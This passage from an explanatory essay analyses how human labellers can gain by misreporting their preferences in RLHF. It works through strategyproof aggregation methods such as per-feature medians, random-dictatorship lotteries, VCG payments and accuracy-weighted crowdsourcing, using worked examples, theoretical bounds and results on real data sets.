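| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the total chooses A. If labeller 1 answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, A seems worth nothing to her. A's total then falls to 0.5, the method chooses B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

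MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible, fails in a similar way. Suppose labeller 2 now gives detail and warmth a weight of 0.5 each. Reply A is worth 0.5 to both labellers, while B is worth 0.75 to labeller 1 and 0.375 to labeller 2, so the method chooses A. If labeller 1 tells the same lie, A again seems worthless to her and the method switches to B.

A single labeller can also do great harm for a tiny gain by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Suppose the method allows weights of up to 10, and ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each. An eleventh cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1. One reply scores 0.9999 for accuracy and zero for everything else. The other scores zero for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and 0.99995 for its number of semicolons. If the eleventh labeller answers as if he cared only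 about semicolons, with a weight of 10, the second reply seems to be worth 9.9995 in total and the first only 9.999, so the company trains its model to give the second. He gains 0.01, and the other ten lose almost 10 between them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even if the company has unlimited data. But the example depends on letting him claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. If the maximum weight were low enough, he couldn't outweigh the others. The other labellers could also exaggerate, and if each claimed a weight of 10 for accuracy, the accurate reply would win easily.

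The company infers labellers' weights from how consistently they choose, rather than asking for them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a weight of 1 for semicolons picks the reply that scores one point higher on semicolons 73% of the time, and someone with a weight of 10 fails to pick it only about once in 22,000 choices. The eleventh labeller can therefore exaggerate by always picking the reply with more semicolons. An honest labeller who makes fewer slips than her colleagues will also seem to care more than they do.

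### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on strategyproof methods, which remove the incentive to lie. With k labellers, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total, or a tenth if there are ten labellers.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a reply with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller. A labeller's favourite reply is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1 and the rest almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, it gives a strategyproof way to run the election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that election must be a dictatorship unless it uses chance or has only two possible outcomes.

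Suppose one of 10 labellers is the dictator. Her favourite reply may be worthless to everyone else, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The model gives her favourite, for a total value of about 1, although her second choice would have produced almost 10. A method that always picks from the same two replies avoids dictatorship, but it can do even worse, because those two replies may be worthless to everybody.

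The paper's main text attributes to Gibbard and Satterthwaite the claim that every strategyproof rule is either a dictatorship or a choice between two fixed options. That form of the claim comes from Allan Gibbard's later work on rules that use chance. The appendix applies this later work to methods with a random element, and says that such a rule, if strategyproof, must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options.

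This leaves out some strategyproof rules. A method could pick a labeller at random and toss a coin between her two favourite replies. She can't gain by lying, since a lie could only replace one of those two with something she likes less. In the appendix's example, everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. This method would choose that shared reply half the time, so it would achieve about half the best total, far more than 1/k.

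The limit itself still seems to hold with a different example. Suppose everyone ranks the shared reply 100th, behind 99 replies that nobody else likes, but values all 100 almost equally. A coin toss between two favourites would never select the shared reply, and a random choice among each person's top 100 would select it only 1% of the time. The total would again be little more than the value a single labeller gets from her own favourite.

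### A median for each feature

The proof lets labellers have any preferences at all. Single-peaked preferences allow a group to use the median rule safely, and Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar restriction that would allow a median of labellers' weights. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most likely.)

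1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate. More comparisons make the range narrower.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each possible model by the medians in that set under which it does worst, and choose the model that does best by this standard.

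Suppose three labellers give humour weights of −2, 1 and 4. The median is 1, so the company makes the model funny. Neither of the other two labellers can move the median closer to their own weight by exaggerating.

The method requires the achievable combinations of features to form a hyperrectangle, meaning that a company can set each feature of its model at any level within its range, whatever the levels of the others. The company can then give the model as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median affects this choice, and a labeller can't change the sign in their favour by lying.

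Real features often conflict. A model can't give the fullest possible answer in the fewest possible words. When features conflict, a median of weights can reward lying, just as a scaled median does when several projects share one budget. Take replies A and B from the earlier table, where more detail leaves no room for warmth, and suppose there are three labellers:

| | Weight for detail | Weight for warmth | Value of A | Value of B |
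|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Labeller 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Median weights | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Median weights if labeller 1 claims 0.2 for warmth | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

If the labellers answer honestly, the median weights favour A. Labeller 1 prefers B and gets it by understating how much she cares about warmth.

Even with the hyperrectangle assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the company has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy choices. Suppose a labeller likes humour slightly, but her answers leave it unclear whether her weight is above or below zero. In step 4, the company may keep the model neutral on humour as a precaution. She could prevent this by exaggerating how much she likes it. Such exaggeration does little harm, since it only makes the direction of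 her preference clearer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee on the model's quality still holds if labellers exaggerate in this way.

They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller can gain no more by lying than a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The number κ is smaller the better her comparisons cover everything the model might do. Most guarantees for this kind of training require data only about what the best model would do, but a liar could push the company towards any model, so here the data must cover them all. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound.

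For honest labellers, the average value of the model falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of labellers. A company that hires ten times as many labellers therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons from each of them just to keep the second part from growing.

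Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best model as labellers and comparisons increase, but this is true only if the median weight approaches the average weight. Their proof assumes that extreme preferences are rare, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 60% of labellers give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 2. The average is 0.2, so a funny model has the higher total value. The median is −1, so the method makes the model as serious as possible. Hiring more labellers doesn't help, because the median stays at −1. If preferences are lopsided like this, the method protects the company from exaggeration by ignoring how much the minority cares.

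### A vote on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the conflict between features by counting votes on whole options. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney. For each choice, the system counts the votes for each option, and an extra vote for an option never makes the system less likely to choose it. A person's vote on one choice doesn't affect any other, so she does best to vote for the option she prefers every time. In the example with three labellers, labellers 1 and 3 both prefer reply B, so B would win an honest majority vote and labeller 1 would have no reason to lie.

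The system could also choose each option with probability equal to its share of the vote, instead of following the majority. If 70 of 100 people would give the kidney to the first patient, it does so 70% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as a random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and follows her preferences in every choice. The company doesn't need a separate model for each person. Language models choose their replies partly at random, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's average effect exactly or as closely as the company likes.

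They also show that ordinary RLHF already works much like this lottery. If a model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, its average effect is the same as if it picked a labeller at random for each choice and copied her answer. Whether this rewards exaggeration depends on how labellers choose when they are honest. If they always pick the option they prefer, however slightly, each label is a vote and the method is strategyproof.

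Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, an honest labeller who prefers a reply by 1 picks it 73% of the time. If she answers as if she preferred it by 3, she picks it 95% of the time. If the model copies her answer once in every 100 choices, her exaggeration raises its chance of choosing that reply by about 0.2 percentage points. She can always gain more by exaggerating further, so no report is optimal. A labeller who already picks the reply she prefers every time cannot exaggerate any further.

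Whether the incentive disappears depends on how consistently an honest labeller picks the reply she prefers, not on the form of the question, since both kinds of labeller only choose between two replies. A labeller who always picks the reply she slightly prefers is telling the truth in the ordinary sense. Under the Bradley-Terry model she is exaggerating, because the model assumes that someone with a slight preference will sometimes pick the other reply, and it estimates the strength of her preference from how often she does.

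RLHF with firm labels is strategyproof, even though labeller 1 gained by lying in the example with four replies. The two cases differ in how the company uses the results. Suppose the trained model gets two of the four replies at random and chooses between them with the probabilities that the fitted rewards imply. The table shows how often it would give each reply.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
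| If labeller 1 is honest | 33% | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| If she lies about B | 33% | 28% | 28% | 11% |

Her lie replaces some of the Bs with Cs and Ds, which she likes less, and doesn't make A any more common. If the company instead trains the model to always give the reply with the highest reward, the same lie changes every answer from B to A. The more a model concentrates on the top reply, the more a labeller can gain by misreporting.

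### What the lottery costs in practice

A random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can favor the worse option. Suppose 90 people prefer X by 1 each and 10 prefer Y by 10 each. Y is slightly better in total, by 100 to 90, but a random dictatorship picks X 90% of the time, which is worse for the group than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a few people care a great deal and most care a little in the opposite direction, it can lose almost all of the available benefit or more. This is worse than the limit of 1/k because they measure benefit relative to a coin toss, so one person's loss can cancel another's gain.

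They then estimated the loss on four sets of real choices. They fitted each person's preferences to that person's own answers and compared the lottery with the model that would bring the highest total benefit.

| Data set | What people chose between | Benefit lost | Average split of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | two patients | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
| Community Alignment | two language model replies | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
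| 412 Food Rescue | two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
| Moral Machine | two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | about 70 to 30 |

The lottery loses less when people agree more, since it then picks the unpopular option less often. If 83 of 100 people wanted one option in every choice and everyone cared equally, the lottery would lose 34% of the benefit. The loss on the kidney data was less than half of that, probably because people agreed most on the choices where the most was at stake. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much each feature mattered rather than whether it was good or bad. The worst case requires a minority that cares a lot and a majority that cares little, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the four data sets.

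These losses are only as reliable as the fitted preferences. On answers left out of the fitting, those preferences predicted 88% of people's choices between patients but only 60% in the Moral Machine, where guessing would get 50%. In the kidney data, people who saw the same pair of patients again chose differently 6.9% of the time. The fitting also estimates how much people care from how consistently they answer, and the totals assume that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's. The calculations leave out misreporting, so they show what a company would lose by using the lottery but not what it would gain.

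When people's choices were nearly deterministic, the lottery spread benefits more evenly than ordinary RLHF or the model with the highest total benefit. But in the Community Alignment data, which covered 2,387 people, all three methods left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe models that guarantee everyone a minimum benefit. These models lower the average benefit, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. The guarantee depends on how strongly people appear to care, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't prove that it is safe from exaggeration.

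### Paying people for honest preferences

A company that wants to account for how strongly people feel could charge them for their influence. In 2024, Haoran Sun and co-authors designed payments for training one model on the preferences of several parties, each with its own reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that such schemes often extend Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. If three hospitals shared a model, one of them could get longer replies only by paying an amount equal to the other two's combined loss from the change.

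This assumes the parties care what the model does and can put a price on it. That is plausible for hospitals, and for advertisers, who already pay for influence in auctions. It is less plausible for labellers, who work for a wage and would have to give some of it back whenever their answers changed the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

### Giving accurate workers more influence

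*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) assumes instead that workers care about their long-term influence or pay, not about what the model says. They want as much influence or pay as possible and may misreport to get it.

In the main example, a navigation app asks drivers whether a certain road is congested and shows them two replies, one saying it is and one saying it isn't. Each driver reports how likely the first reply is to be right. The app trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. Sensors in the road later show which reply was correct, and the app adjusts each driver's weight.

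The way the app adjusts the weights determines whether drivers are honest. Suppose it gives a driver a weight of 1 if her report was within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise, where the truth is 1 for a congested road and 0 for a clear one. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely has an expected weight of 0.3 if she reports 60%. If she reports 80%, she has a 60% chance of a weight of 1, so her expected weight doubles to 0.6.

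Hao and Duan instead multiply her weight by

1 − α × (her report − the truth)²,

where α is a small positive number. Like the binarized scoring rule in the experiment with red and blue urns, this formula penalises the squared error, so a driver can expect the largest weight if she reports her true belief.

Hedge, a popular alternative, also uses squared errors but shrinks a driver's weight exponentially with the error. An especially accurate report then raises her weight by more than an equally inaccurate one lowers it, which gives her a reason to gamble. If she thinks congestion is likely, she does best to overstate how likely.

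Hao and Duan also reject the median. It works well for Kleine Buening and colleagues because they are balancing preferences and have no correct answer to find. When there is a correct answer, the median can ignore the one driver who knows it. Under the new rule, the app's predictions become almost as good on average as those of the most accurate driver. After T rounds with N drivers, the app's total squared error exceeds that driver's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2).

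That guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 50 drivers and weekly updates, it limits the excess error to 0.42 a week after 100 weeks. The app could achieve an error of 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so the guarantee rules out very little after almost two years. The limit falls to 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. The rule may work much faster than the guarantee requires. In the paper's experiments, the most accurate worker gained most of the influence within the period studied.

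The proof also covers only a driver's own weight. Her share of the total depends on the other drivers' weights too, and the sensor data change those as well, so honesty may not be best for a driver who wants the largest possible share. The rule also requires a fact to check reports against. No sensor can show which of two condolence letters is better, so the rule can't replace the comparisons that labellers make for most language models.

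Even when the app can check the facts, drivers may care about what it reports. A woman who wants less traffic on her street could report that it is congested when it is clear. The sensors would show that the report was false, and each false report would reduce the weight given to her reports. But if she answers honestly about every other street, she will keep most of her influence over what the app reports about her own.
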